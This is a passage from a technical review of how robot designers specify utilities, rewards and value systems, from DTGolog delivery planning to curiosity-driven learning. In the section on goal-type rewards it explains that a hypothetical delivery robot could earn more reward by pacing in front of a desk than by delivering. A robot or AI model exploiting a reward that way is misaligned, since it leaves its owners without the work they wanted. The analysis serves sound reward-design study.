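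The designer also supplies a model of the robot's actions and their rewards. The model represents an action with an uncertain result as a choice by "nature" among several actions with certain results. In the paper's example, a trip ends at the intended office with probability 0.9 and in the hallway otherwise, and the robot uses its sensors to find out where it is. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, then calculates a policy, the policy's expected value and the probability that it will complete the program. For an action with a certain result, the interpreter adds the present reward to the value of the remaining program. For an uncertain action, it weights the value of each continuation by its probability. Where the program leaves a choice open, the interpreter evaluates every option and keeps the best.

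In the mail program, each successful delivery earns a reward that falls steadily until the recipient's deadline, and the rewards for different people add up. Suppose that delivering the director's mail at time t, in seconds, earns 30 − t/10, and delivering a colleague's earns 15 − t/20. The robot reaches its first recipient after 50 seconds and its second after 150. If both people are in, serving the director first earns 25 + 7.5 = 32.5, and serving the colleague first earns 12.5 + 15 = 27.5. If there is only a 0.4 probability that the director is in, the expected totals are 17.5 and 18.5, so the robot should serve the colleague first. When Boutilier and colleagues lowered the probability that a high-priority recipient was in, the robot likewise scheduled a low-priority one first, without anyone having to rewrite the program.

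A written function also lets the owner discover that a number doesn't have the effect it seems to have. An owner who wants the robot to serve the director sooner might raise her starting reward from 30 to 60, but the colleague would still come first, by 30.5 to 29.5. As long as neither deadline passes, the starting reward doesn't affect the order, which depends on how fast each reward falls and how likely each person is to be in.

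For the office trial, the researchers used a B21, a wheeled research robot with a laser range finder, to carry mail and coffee around their building. Someone loaded it in the main office, DTGolog chose a recipient, and the robot drove there. The recipient pressed a button to confirm the delivery. If nobody pressed it within a set time, the robot recorded a failed attempt and went on to the next person. Planning took about 1 second for three recipients, 9 seconds for four and 6 minutes for five. Under the model, the resulting policies had success probabilities of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.88. The trial is evidence that the method can run a physical robot, but it doesn't establish how reliably, because the paper doesn't report how many real deliveries succeeded.

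The restrictions in the program made this planning possible. When the researchers allowed every feasible action at every step, the planner could look only seven actions ahead in about a minute, barely enough to serve one person. Serving five people took about thirty actions. A Markov decision process for five people and seven locations would have had more than 2.7 billion states. The restrictions can also make the robot miss better plans. Because the program serves one person at a time, the robot never plans to take parcels to two neighbouring offices on the same trip.

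The utility function covered delivery but not the office delivery robot's other two duties, avoiding collisions and recharging. A separate navigation package handled collision avoidance, so the planner never compared the harm of a collision with that of a delay. Recharging was a possible extension for a robot serving dozens of people.

Later work extended the approach. In *Logic-based Robot Control in Highly Dynamic Domains*, Ferrein and Lakemeyer describe Readylog, a dialect of Golog with decision-theoretic planning that they used for soccer and service robots. *Decision Making in Uncertain Real-World Domains Using DT-Golog* explores whether DT-Golog can be used to compare designs for a decision-making agent, each made up of a program template and a reward function. More recently, according to Yang, large language models have begun to serve as high-level planners in hybrid robot architectures.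 Such a planner can produce a sequence of actions without giving the owner a reward function to inspect.

### McFarland's robots and the economics of animals

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, approached robot design through the problem of maintaining essential supplies, such as an animal's food and water. An animal can't eat and drink at the same time, and it dies if it goes too short of either food or water. Researchers in animal behaviour usually describe such choices as minimising a cost, which is the same as maximising utility if utility is defined as negative cost. According to *Utility and rational decision-making*, McFarland and Bösser used quadratic cost functions to model simple choices by robots.

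A quadratic cost penalizes large deficits disproportionately. Suppose the delivery robot's battery is 6 units short and 4 parcels are waiting. The cost is the sum of the squares, 36 + 16 = 52. Charging by one unit lowers the cost by 11, while delivering one parcel lowers it by 7, so the robot should charge. After two units of charging, both deficits are 4 and the two activities are equally worthwhile. With a linear cost, whichever activity was better at the start would stay better until its deficit was gone.

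McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied robots that repeat a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. They showed that a simple rule based on cue and deficit can manage two resources, as Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) report in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*. The deficit is how much of a resource the robot lacks, and the cue is how strongly it senses a chance to get more. One way to combine them is to multiply them, which lets the robot take opportunities as they come, without a plan. If the battery deficit is 0.5 and the robot is passing a charger with a cue of 0.8, charging scores 0.40 and beats a delivery with a deficit of 0.6 and a cue of 0.5, which scores 0.30. Further away, where the charger's cue is only 0.2, charging scores 0.10 and the robot goes on delivering.

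Wawerla and Vaughan object that this rule leaves out what a robot loses by switching between activities. They also find it hard to see how the rule would handle work that loses value over time, because the rule doesn't look ahead.

A designer must distinguish the real consequences of a robot's behaviour from the values in the function it optimises. If a robot runs out of power in a corridor, the office may lose an afternoon's deliveries, whatever number the software assigns to an empty battery. *Utility and rational decision-making* draws a similar distinction between rational and intelligent behaviour. An agent is rational if it tries to maximise its utility, but it behaves intelligently only if evolution or learning has shaped that utility appropriately. Natural selection acts against animals whose priorities suit their environment badly, but the designer has to check that a hand-written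 function suits the robot's environment. If the function assigns a penalty of 100 to a stranding that should count as 500, the robot can optimise perfectly and still strand itself too often.

The owner may also want something other than the robot's survival. Wawerla and Vaughan assume an owner who wants as much discounted work as possible and doesn't care how long the robot lasts. They show that only two rules for stopping work can then be optimal: the robot either stops when it has just enough charge to reach the charger, or works until the battery is flat and never moves again.

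A small change in the discount factor can determine whether the robot should return to its charger or work until its battery is flat. Wawerla and Vaughan's simulated robot has a 2.8 ampere-hour battery and an 85-second trip between charger and work site. It draws 4 amperes while working and 2 while driving, and it charges at 2. If it always charges fully and the discount factor is 0.9997 per second, their formulas value an endless cycle of work and charging at about 1.11 times the first work session, and working until the battery is flat at 1.01 times, so the robot should return to the charger. With a discount factor of 0.999, the figures are 1.0005 and 1.004, so the robot should run its battery flat. If it charges for only 15 minutes at a time, at the same discount factor, the cycle is worth more again, at 1.31 against 1.09. Wawerla and Vaughan also show that a full charge is not always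 best. The utility function includes only the value of work, so if an office would have to send someone to fetch the robot, the designer would need to add a penalty for that.

### The Chalmers utility function method

Mattias Wahde and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden wanted to avoid setting every utility by hand. In their method, the designer gives the robot a repertoire of behaviours, such as "drive on" and "charge", and each behaviour Bᵢ has a utility function

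Uᵢ = Uᵢ(s, p, x)

Here s stands for external variables such as sensor readings, and p for internal physical variables such as battery charge. The internal abstract variables x act roughly like hormones. At regular intervals, the robot computes the utility of each behaviour and runs the one with the highest utility. Decision theory instead assigns utility to outcomes.

*Behavioral organization* (Wahde, 2007) explains the abstract variables with a robot that either moves or charges. Its battery charge E runs from 0 to 1. Moving has utility U₁ = −0.5 + E², and charging has utility U₂ = 0. The robot moves until E drops to about 0.707, where U₁ reaches zero, and then starts to charge. As soon as E rises slightly, U₁ becomes positive and the robot moves again, so it keeps switching rapidly between the two behaviours. An abstract variable x, which is 1 during charging and 0 otherwise, prevents this.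 If U₂ = 0.3x, the robot still starts to charge at 0.707, but it continues until E reaches about 0.89, where U₁ exceeds 0.3.

For most robots, the designer chooses only the general form of each function, often a second-degree polynomial:

U(s, p) = a₀₀ + a₁₀s + a₀₁p + a₂₀s² + a₁₁sp + a₀₂p²

An evolutionary algorithm finds the coefficients. It tests a population of robots with different coefficients, usually in simulation, and forms the next generation by recombining and randomly changing the coefficients of the more successful ones. Fitness measures how well a robot does what the designer wants, and the designer defines it only for behaviours that perform the robot's task. The robot itself maximises utility from moment to moment. *A study of multiple behavior implementations* (Sandholt and Wahde, 2004) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a point for each square metre it sweeps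 and nothing for charging. A robot that never charges soon stops earning points, so the algorithm favours utility functions that make charging the most useful behaviour when the battery is low.

*Behavioral organization* derives the best functions exactly for one simplified case. The task yields little at first and has diminishing returns later, and an emptier battery charges more slowly. With the chapter's parameter values, the robot gains the most fitness per unit of time if it starts charging when the battery drops to about 61 percent and goes back to work when it reaches about 88 percent. A designer who guessed might well have chosen a much lower threshold for starting to charge.

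Pettersson and Wahde (2005), in *Application of the utility function method for behavioral organization*, tried the method on a harder problem, a simulated one-legged hopping robot. It had to cross an arena with moving obstacles, recharging often on the way, and could move forward, move backward, stop or charge. Each behaviour's utility was a second-degree polynomial in five variables: three proximity sensor readings, the battery level and one abstract variable. The polynomial had 21 coefficients and the abstract variable needed three more parameters, for a total of 96 across the four behaviours. The algorithm soon found how to select behaviours successfully, but the robot still failed to cross the whole arena. The researchers blamed the separately evolved behaviours, such as hopping forward, rather than the selection between them. When they replaced the detailed physical model of the robot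 with one close to a moving point, it crossed without a collision. The result supports using the method to choose among behaviours that already work.

*Behavioral Selection Using the Utility Function Method* (Wahde, Pettersson and colleagues, 2005) reports that high-order polynomials gave the best results in a test with a simple guard robot, but took longer to evolve. With five variables, each behaviour's polynomial has 21 coefficients at second degree and 56 at third. Wahde's group continued to present the method in later work, including *The utility function method for behaviour selection in autonomous robots* (2010).

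Evolving the coefficients saves labour but loses much of the transparency that made written utilities attractive. An owner who could dispute a written formula such as 30 − t/10 can hardly dispute 96 evolved coefficients. The fitness measure is still readable, but it can contain a trade-off that nobody intended. In another of the chapter's examples, an exploration robot earns fitness for time spent driving straight in a 50-second run, which ends early if the robot collides. A collision at 10 seconds can therefore lose the robot up to 40 seconds of fitness, but one at 49 seconds loses it at most one. The evolved robots did avoid collisions for the full 50 seconds, although avoiding one near the end could add little to their fitness.

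### Yang's hierarchy of needs

*Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (2020) lists five levels of needs for Yang's robots, modelled on Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Safety needs, such as avoiding collisions, come first, followed by basic needs, such as energy and time. Capability needs concern the task, such as being able to carry supplies. Teaming needs concern the group's utility and survival, and learning needs concern self-improvement. A robot turns to each level after satisfying the ones below it.

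In Yang's survey, each level has an expected value. For the safety level it is

N_s = Σ Sᵢ · P(Sᵢ | X, T)

Sᵢ is the utility of safety feature *i*, X is what the robot has perceived or heard from other robots, and T is its task. Suppose the delivery robot has two safety features, a clear path with utility 10 and working fault detection with utility 4. In the short corridor, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.95, so N_s = 9 + 3.8 = 12.8. In the long corridor, the path is clear with probability 0.99, so N_s = 9.9 + 3.8 = 13.7.

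The formula for basic needs has the same form, except that its probabilities also depend on N_s. Let sufficient charge have utility 6 and wireless contact utility 3. The robot has sufficient charge with probability 0.95 after the short corridor and 0.7 after the long one, and it has wireless contact with probability 0.9 in both. The formula then gives 8.4 for the short corridor and 6.9 for the long one.

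Yang combines the levels as a union, N = N_s ∪ N_b ∪ N_c ∪ N_t ∪ N_l. On the first level, safety, the short corridor has a value of 12.8 and the long one 13.7. On the second level, the values are 8.4 and 6.9. A union only collects these numbers, so it doesn't determine which corridor is better. If the values are simply added, the short corridor is better, by 21.2 to 20.6. If safety counts double, the long one is better, by 34.3 to 34.0. If safety always comes first, the long one is better whatever the other values are. Making the higher levels conditional on the lower ones doesn't determine the choice either, because it affects the probabilities and not how much each level counts.

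The written descriptions of the hierarchy put safety first. *How Can Robots Trust Each Other For Better Cooperation* (2021), which uses the same hierarchy to assess trust between robots, makes safety needs a precondition for calculating basic needs. But the formulas don't specify how high N_s must be for safety to count as satisfied. The experimental evidence is also limited. In Yang's table of value systems, those based on a needs hierarchy were tested in simulation or, in one case, on the Robotarium, a shared laboratory for small robots.

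### Strict priority, weights and limits

Strict priority for safety, taken literally, means comparing plans by their chance of a collision and considering deliveries only to break ties. This violates continuity, the axiom that requires a break-even probability. Suppose the owner compares keeping the robot in its dock with sending it on a trip that ends in a safe delivery with probability p and in a collision otherwise. Under strict priority, the dock is better for every p below 1, even 0.999999999, and the trip is better at p = 1. No p makes the two equally good, so no single utility function can represent the preference.

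A robot with this preference would stay in its dock if the dock is safer than the corridor. Even if it had to leave, deliveries would rarely affect its route, because two estimated collision probabilities are almost never exactly equal. In a rescue, the rule could keep robots out of the rubble, even though *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* measures group utility by the lives and valuable property saved.

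Boutilier and colleagues use a much milder priority in DTGolog. Their interpreter always ranks a policy with some chance of completing the program above one with none, and otherwise ranks policies by expected value. They warn that dynamic programming would not work with some ways of ranking plans by several criteria, but it does work with theirs.

Designers usually replace strict priority with a finite weight or a hard constraint. With a finite weight, a collision carries a large but limited penalty, and the robot subtracts that penalty times the probability of a collision from each plan's utility. With a hard constraint, the robot rejects every plan whose collision probability exceeds a limit and picks the best of the rest. The figures below show both methods applied to a careful delivery robot.

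| | Stay in dock | Long corridor | Short corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| Value of the delivery | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Expected utility if a collision costs 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Expected utility if a collision costs 10,000 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Allowed under a limit of 0.0005 | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot takes the short corridor when the penalty is below about 6,700, takes the long one when it is between about 6,700 and 30,000, and stays in the dock when it is higher. This is the engineers' most convincing case for explicit utilities, because the owner can see exactly which judgement decides the route.

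The owner must also be willing to make that judgement. Giving a collision a finite weight means stating how bad it is to hurt someone, which many owners would rather not do. It also means that enough deliveries can justify a collision. At forty trips a day, a robot that always takes the short corridor will have a collision about once a month. If the owner finds that unacceptable, the weight was too low or the probabilities were wrong.

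A hard constraint requires the owner to set a limit instead of a price. With a limit of 0.0005, the robot takes the long corridor. The robot ignores differences in risk within the limit, so it would accept a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001 to save one second. It also rejects any plan above the limit, whatever the benefit, and would refuse a trip at 0.00051 even to bring someone urgently needed medicine. If every plan exceeds the limit, the constraint rules them all out, and the designer must provide a fallback such as stopping and calling for help.

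The period the limit covers also matters. A limit of 0.0005 per trip still allows about a 2 percent chance of a collision over forty trips. A daily limit controls the total, but the robot must keep track of the risk it has already taken, and a risky morning can leave it unable to deliver in the afternoon. Limits on probability can also violate independence, as the example of the locked fire door showed. A designer can combine the two repairs by setting a limit and also penalizing any risk below it. This gives the robot a reason to choose the safer of two permitted routes, but the owner then has to specify both the limit and the size of the penalty.

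## Robots that learn where utility is found

The designers of DTGolog's mail robot knew the building, the people in it and the events that should earn a reward, but the Coruña group builds robots for places their designers have never seen. In *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020) argue that the designer can then specify only something inside the robot, such as a battery level to maintain, because goals and rewards refer to particular states of a building. In the paper, the robot still obtains utility by lowering a drive, and its expected utility is the probability of reaching a goal multiplied by the utility there.

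Only a few points in most surroundings provide any utility. To find its way to them, the robot has to learn from its traces, the sequences of perceptual states it has passed through. Gordon, Kawamura and Wilkes had earlier taken a similar position in *Neuromorphically Inspired Appraisal-Based Decision Making in a Cognitive Robot* (2010). They wanted a robot called ISAC to derive utility functions from its memory of past episodes, so that no programmer had to write them. They objected to learning methods that need a fixed list of features, because the list may leave out something relevant.

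### Few traces, noisy sensors and places that look alike

MotivEn, the motivational engine in the Coruña group's architecture, finds goals and builds the utility models that lead to them. The obvious utility model is a neural network that computes a precise expected utility from all the sensor readings. In their 2019 paper, Romero and colleagues say such a network is very difficult to obtain directly when the state space is continuous and may be ambiguous.

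In its first weeks in a new building, the delivery robot has few successes to learn from. If it wanders and happens on a charger once in fifty outings, a thousand outings give it twenty successful traces. Each trace is a line through a space with perhaps ten sensor dimensions, and a network can fit twenty such lines in many ways that give different values elsewhere. Noise in the readings makes the fit worse, and ambiguity adds an error that more data won't remove. For example, two corridors may look identical to the robot although only one leads to the charger. If the robot visits both equally often, always succeeds from one and never from the other, and docking has utility 10, the network learns an expected utility of 5 for both, although the correct values are 10 and 0.

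The robot also needs a decent model to reach the charger often, but it can learn one only by reaching the charger often.

### Following one sensor at a time

Prieto and colleagues start with a rougher model, the separable utility region, which is an area of the state space where expected utility correlates with the reading of a single sensor. Inside the region, the robot judges a candidate state only by the change in that reading.

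The readings below come from an invented trip on which the delivery robot found its charger. The robot can see the charger's small light only from inside the charging room, and a wireless router hangs above the room's door.

| Steps before docking | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless signal | 20 | 34 | 51 | 66 | 80 | 74 | 77 | 70 | 72 |
| Brightness of the light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 49 | 71 | 90 |

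Over the last four steps, the brightness rises every time while the wireless signal fluctuates. If other successful trips show the same pattern, the robot has its first region, which covers everywhere it can see the light and in which brighter is better. To choose an action there, the robot uses its world model to predict the brightness each available action would lead to. For example, if the brightness is 30 and the model predicts 49 for driving ahead and 26 for turning left, the robot drives ahead, regardless of the wireless signal.

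This rule doesn't help in the corridor, where the brightness is 0 everywhere. But once the robot can reliably reach the charger from anywhere in the first region, it only needs to get to the edge of that region, so the edge can serve as a sub-goal. The robot looks for a sensor whose reading changes steadily on the way there. The wireless signal climbs from 20 to 66 while the light is still out of view, so the corridor becomes a second region. A falling reading works just as well. In the lift lobby, daylight may fade as the robot moves from the windows towards the corridor, which gives a third region. Romero and colleagues describe this recursion in the 2019 paper, where each consolidated area becomes the goal of a new utility function until the robot can reach the charger from anywhere.

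The more regions the robot has to cross, the less likely it is to reach the charger. If following the right sensor works 90 percent of the time in each of the three regions, the robot reaches the charger from the lobby with a probability of about 0.73. If docking has a utility of 10, the expected utility is 9 in the charging room, 8.1 in the corridor and 7.3 in the lobby. The rule "brighter is better" gives the robot only a direction, so the robot would have to count its successes to learn how likely it is to arrive. An owner who wants the robot to weigh a trip to the charger against an urgent delivery needs these probabilities and expected utilities.

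According to Prieto and colleagues, relying on one sensor makes the models largely independent of noise and of changes in the surroundings. If a cleaner moves the charger across the room, the light moves with it and the first region still works, whereas a value function based on map positions would send the robot to an empty corner. But if the charger moves to another room, the wireless signal leads the robot to the wrong door, and it has to learn the corridor again. Relying on one sensor can also leave the robot stuck, because if a desk stands between it and the charger, every move around the desk may at first dim the light.

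### From coarse regions to a precise value function

Prieto and colleagues tested the regions on two tasks, in simulation and on real robots. One was a variant of collect-a-ball, a classic exercise in which a robot has to fetch a ball. It took place in changing surroundings, where a memorised route would soon fail, so it suits the claim about change. The other was a gathering problem, in which robots have to come together. They conclude that the method responded well and call it "highly promising". Romero and colleagues tested the chaining of sub-goals on a real robot in the 2019 paper.

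In 2018, Romero and colleagues used coarse models to prepare for precise ones, a process they call re-description. The robot first extracts simple sensor correlations from its traces. By following these correlations, it reaches its goals more often and produces additional traces, which are used to train a neural-network value function. The researchers tried this on a real task in which two robots had to coordinate.

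Coarse regions could greatly reduce the number of outings the delivery robot needs to train its network. Suppose training takes 300 successful traces. At one success in fifty outings, the robot would need 15,000 outings. If the regions raise its success rate to thirty in fifty, it needs 500. The data will be lopsided, though, because nearly all of it comes from routes the robot chose using the regions. If a shortcut leads through a room where no single sensor indicates the way, the network will have little data showing that the shortcut is useful, so the robot has to keep exploring a little even after the regions work.

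### What the robot found and what its designers supplied

The 2020 paper describes a robot that trained its utility models without being given a task. Romero and colleagues placed a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, at a table with two blocks, a button and a box. Two built-in drives made it seek unfamiliar states and repeat effects it had not predicted. While moving its arm, it knocked the orange block. The block's unexpected movement became a temporary goal, and the robot kept pushing the block until it could do so consistently. Later, a reflex closed its gripper when an object ended up between the pads, and the robot learned to grasp through the same process.

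For each skill, a neural network learned the expected utility from the robot's own samples. Its two inputs were the distance to the object and the speed of the gripper, and it had two hidden layers of five units, with only about fifty adjustable parameters in total. For pushing, expected utility was highest at zero distance with the gripper moving fast enough. For grasping, it rose as the gripper came closer and slowed down. A rule based on distance alone would bring the gripper to the block but could not complete the push, which also needs speed.

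The networks could be this small because the designers had chosen the two inputs. Romero and colleagues concede in their 2023 review that every architecture they examined relies on its designers to decide which features of the sensor data matter. *Open-Ended Learning* argues that rewards for tasks are not enough to make a robot build better representations by itself. In 2022, the Coruña group began using neural networks to learn such representations.

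The designers had to specify the useful result they wanted from the Baxter, which was assembled parts in a storage area. They gave the robot a drive equal to 1 − a·s, where a is 1 if a detector finds the blocks assembled and s is 1 if the piece is in the storage area. The drive falls to 0 only when both are 1, so the formula fixes in advance which event provides utility. The robot can learn which states and actions lead to that event, but it can't discover that some other arrangement of the blocks would serve the owner better. In this trial, it also started with six policies and a set of goals in memory.

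With the ball and the charger, too, the robot learns how to reach something whose value the designer set. This is consistent with the group's position, because they never wanted the robot to choose its own purpose, but it limits what the designer can leave to the robot. The limit differs among the delivery robot's three duties. For charging, the designer needs only the battery gauge, which works in any building. Handing over a parcel has no such gauge, so someone has to provide a signal, such as a button for the recipient, and decide what counts as a delivery. Learning to avoid people from experience is dangerous, because the robot would have to collide with some of them to learn where collisions happen. A designer can reduce that danger by treating closeness as a loss, and Romero and colleagues mention distance sensors for this purpose in the 2020 paper.

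### Sub-goals from remembered situations

A newer method from Coruña keeps the backward chain but does not depend on finding one informative sensor. Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots*, build sub-goals from perceptual classes, which are sets of sensor states the robot groups together. One kind of class contains the states from which a given action leads to a goal. If the goal is "parcel on desk 12" and the action is opening the gripper, the class might contain all the states in which the robot is at desk 12 holding the parcel.

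In the top-down method, reaching such a class becomes a goal with its own reward once the robot's confidence in recognising it passes a threshold. Confidence is the share of recent classifications that were correct, so 18 out of 20 gives 0.9. The robot then learns ways to reach the class, and their starting states form further classes that can become goals in turn. The designer doesn't have to reward the intermediate steps.

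The bottom-up method compares goals and classes that the robot learned at different times. For example, the robot may have learned to reach the mail room to collect parcels, and separately learned that it can print labels from anywhere in the mail room. Reaching the mail room then becomes a sub-goal of printing labels, even though the robot has never gone there for that reason. If printing works only at one counter, reaching the mail room gives the robot only a chance of being in the right place. The method makes the link however small that chance is, although the group's definition of expected utility would multiply the utility by it. The robot rejects any link that would create a loop, and it makes each sub-goal less active than the goal above it, so that it goes straight for the final goal when it can skip a step.

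Fallas Hernández and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot that sorts fruit by weight. The robot has to pick up a fruit, put it on a scale and drop it into the right-hand basket if it is acceptable or the left-hand one if not. A button on the table switches a light on and off but is irrelevant to the task. The robot uses ten sensor values and builds a tree of sub-goals as it interacts with the table. Its designers supplied eight policies, including picking up and weighing a fruit, so the trial concerns how to order existing skills. *Using perceptual classes to dream policies in open-ended learning robotics* addresses how to learn the skills themselves. It proposes that a robot practise internally, or "dream", and notes that without an explicit reward function the robot needs another way to determine expected utility.

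Yang's survey still lists building goal and sub-goal hierarchies in continuous, ambiguous state spaces as an open problem. But its sentence on this follows the summary of the Coruña group's 2019 paper almost word for word, so it's weak evidence of how far the field has progressed since then.

### One reward formula for each type of goal

Another way to avoid writing a reward for every task is to write one for each type of goal. Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues (2018) define four such rewards in *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*. In the table, Sₜ is the robot's present state, G the goal, d a distance and ρ a threshold. In their experiments, the robot received 1 at each step where the reward's condition held and −1 otherwise.

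| Type of goal | Condition for a reward of 1 | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | d(Sₜ, G) < ρ | Keep the battery nearly full |
| Approach | d(Sₜ, G) < d(Sₜ₋₁, G) and d(Sₜ, G) > ρ | Head for desk 12 |
| Avoidance | d(Sₜ, G) > d(Sₜ₋₁, G) and d(Sₜ₋₁, G) > ρ | Move away from a person |
| Achievement | d(Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁, G) < ρ | Have one parcel fewer on board |

The goals came from earlier work in which an e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, moved at random. A clustering program grouped its experiences, and the centre of each group became a goal. Dhakan and colleagues then ran ten trials of 25,000 steps for each goal, using a simulated e-puck in a walled arena five metres square.

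The robot learned to regain and hold eight of the twelve maintenance goals, all eight of which involved driving at a steady speed. It almost never managed the other four, such as stopping for an obstacle ahead, mostly because it was seldom near a wall in the right orientation. It did worse on the achievement goals. Of the seventeen that Dhakan and colleagues consider valid, it achieved two easily (one of which was to change nothing), six a few times and nine never. They attribute five of the nine failures to lack of opportunity and four to the coarse steps in which the program recorded speed and direction. Their conclusion that all the valid goals "will be learnt" goes beyond these results.

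It is hard to tell how much of the robot's success with the approach reward came from learning, because Dhakan and colleagues don't report how often a robot moving at random would earn it. One of the twelve goals described an impossible situation, with a wall near the right and front-left sensors but not near the front-right sensor between them. The robot still earned a reward for approaching that goal on 37 percent of steps, about as often as for the possible goals.

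Taken literally, the approach formula penalises arrival. With a threshold of 1 metre, a delivery robot waiting at desk 12 receives −1 at every step. If it starts 2 metres away, backs off 3 metres in one fast move and returns in three slower ones, it receives −1 once and then 1 three times, a gain of 2. It therefore earns more reward by pacing in front of the desk than by delivering. The designer can prevent this by switching to a maintenance or achievement reward at the right moment. Dhakan and colleagues propose combining the reward types, but in their demonstrations they wrote the switching rules by hand. With those rules, a simpler state description and only three actions, the robot earned rewards on 67 percent of steps when following walls and 54 percent when avoiding obstacles.

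With these formulas, the designer doesn't have to describe each task, but the formulas don't account for how much each task matters. Keeping clear of a person and heading for a desk both earn 1, so a designer who uses the formulas unchanged gives the two goals equal weight.

### Four levels of motivation

The 2023 review by Romero and colleagues grades cognitive architectures by how much of this work the robot does itself.

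| Level | Where the goals come from | What the motivational system does | Architectures in the review's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The designer sets one goal | Guides the robot to it | 6, including ACT-R |
| 1 | The designer sets several goals | Also selects which are active | 4, including CLARION |
| 2 | The designer sets several goals | Also generates sub-goals | 4, including Soar and the group's own MDB |
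| 3 | Nobody knows the goals at design time | Discovers goals, selects among them and guides the robot | 3: GRAIL, IMPACT and iCub |

The group places its own Multilevel Darwinist Brain (MDB) at level 2, which fits the trials with separable utility regions. The Baxter robot that turned an accidental knock against a block into a goal came closer to level 3, although it pushed the block for practice and not to meet anyone's need. The top level is also less well established than the table suggests, because the review's text puts iCub at level 2 and names only GRAIL and IMPACT as possibly suited to open-ended learning. It adds that these two were tested in simulation or in tests that covered only part of a robotic system.

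A robot can reach level 3 without being useful. Romero and colleagues object that systems driven by intrinsic motivation try to learn as much as possible from their surroundings, regardless of what the robot is for. For example, an office robot of this kind could become expert at pressing lift buttons without ever delivering a parcel.

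## Value systems modelled on brains and on curiosity

The Coruña group's Baxter learned to push blocks because of its built-in drives, not because it was assigned the task. Some roboticists think a designer should start from signals like these, which mark a few events as good, bad or interesting from the first day. The robot then develops its other values from experience, without the designer ever ranking outcomes. The delivery robot might leave the factory with a negative signal for bumps and a positive one for charging, and learn in the building what else to approach or avoid.

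### Innate and acquired value

Innate value is the built-in response of a robot's value system to certain events, such as pressure on the bumper. Acquired value is a response that the system develops to other events because they occur together with the original ones. For example, after a few weeks, the sight of a crowded doorway may trigger the same signal as a bump.

The model for this is the brain's neuromodulatory systems, groups of cells that release substances such as dopamine. Friston and colleagues considered them well suited to the job partly because they broadcast their responses over wide areas. A broadcast signal can't single out the connection that caused the trouble, so a learning rule has to do that, usually by changing only connections that were active at the time. A simple rule of this type is

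Δw = η · v · x · y

where w is the strength of a connection, x the activity of the sensing unit, y the activity of the motor unit, v the value signal and η the learning rate. Suppose the connection from "crowd ahead" to "drive on" has strength 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and a bump gives v = −1. If both units are fully active, the first bump lowers the connection to 0.3 and the second to 0.1. The connection from "empty corridor" stays the same, because that unit was silent. If a similar rule also changes the connections from the camera to the value system, the sight of a crowd will eventually produce a negative v before anyone is hurt.

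Yang takes a general description of such value systems from Merrick's 2017 survey. Input nodes receive information from the sensors, output nodes trigger behaviour, and the weights on the paths between them indicate how likely a given reaction is. The initial weights represent innate values, and an update rule produces acquired ones. Of the 21 value-system designs in Yang's table, nine use intrinsic motivations such as novelty or surprise, eight use what the table calls extrinsic ones, such as taste or hunger, and four combine the two.

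### Robots that taste blocks

Sporns and two co-authors tested acquired value with Darwin V, a simulated nervous system that controlled NOMAD, a mobile robot. NOMAD explored an area containing striped objects and objects covered in blobs. At first, only an object's "taste" triggered the value system. The value signals changed the connections between the visual and motor parts of the network until the robot approached striped objects and avoided blob-covered ones on sight. Connections from vision to the value system also changed, so that the sight of an object alone could trigger a value signal.

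When the researchers disabled acquired value, the value signal no longer shifted to events that came before the taste, and the learned avoidance soon disappeared. This is probably because a robot that avoids an object never tastes it again, so only the value signal triggered by sight can keep the avoidance going. With acquired value intact, the robot could also learn in two stages. If a sound regularly came before a bad-tasting object appeared, the robot learned to reject the object on sight and later to respond to the sound alone.

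Edelman (2007) describes a successor, Darwin VII, which tasted blocks by measuring their electrical conductance. Gripping a striped steel block, which conducted well, sent an appetitive signal to the value system, while blocks with blobs conducted poorly and tasted bad. The pairing of stripes with good taste was arbitrary. The designers specified which conductance readings were good, and the robot learned which visual patterns predicted them.

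According to Yang, the 2009 robot CARL-1 was built to test whether simulated neuromodulators could play a wider role by shaping learning, directing attention and selecting actions. The robot learned to predict whether a stimulus had positive or negative value, and to approach or avoid it accordingly.

These experiments show that a robot can learn useful reactions from very little built-in information, but not that it can make the trade-offs needed in an office. Doubling the strength of the bump signal in the rule above would make the delivery robot learn to avoid crowds after about half as many collisions, but it wouldn't determine how long a detour the robot should accept to avoid a crowd.

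### Novelty in SAIL and learning progress in the AIBO

Curiosity gives value to the robot's own experience and not to any particular object. Huang and Weng, in *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots* (2002), modelled habituation, the weakening of an animal's response to a stimulus that keeps recurring. Their robot SAIL predicted what it would sense after each action, and the novelty n was the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, relative to the usual size of that difference. A human teacher could also press a "good" or "bad" button. The reward combined the three:

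reward = α · p + β · g + (1 − α − β) · n

Here p is the punishment and g is the positive reward. Huang and Weng gave punishment the greatest weight and novelty the least. SAIL used Q-learning to learn from the combined reward.

In simulation, the robot could stare in one direction or turn its neck 30 degrees left or right. Without a teacher, it stared at first, then looked around, and after 300 steps it could predict every view and chose its actions almost at random. When the teacher rewarded left turns and punished the other actions, it mostly turned left. In another test, the program showed a randomly chosen image of a toy each time the robot looked straight ahead. The robot kept failing to predict the image, so it kept staring. When the teacher then punished staring and rewarded right turns, the robot turned right almost every time, although the toy images were as unpredictable as before.

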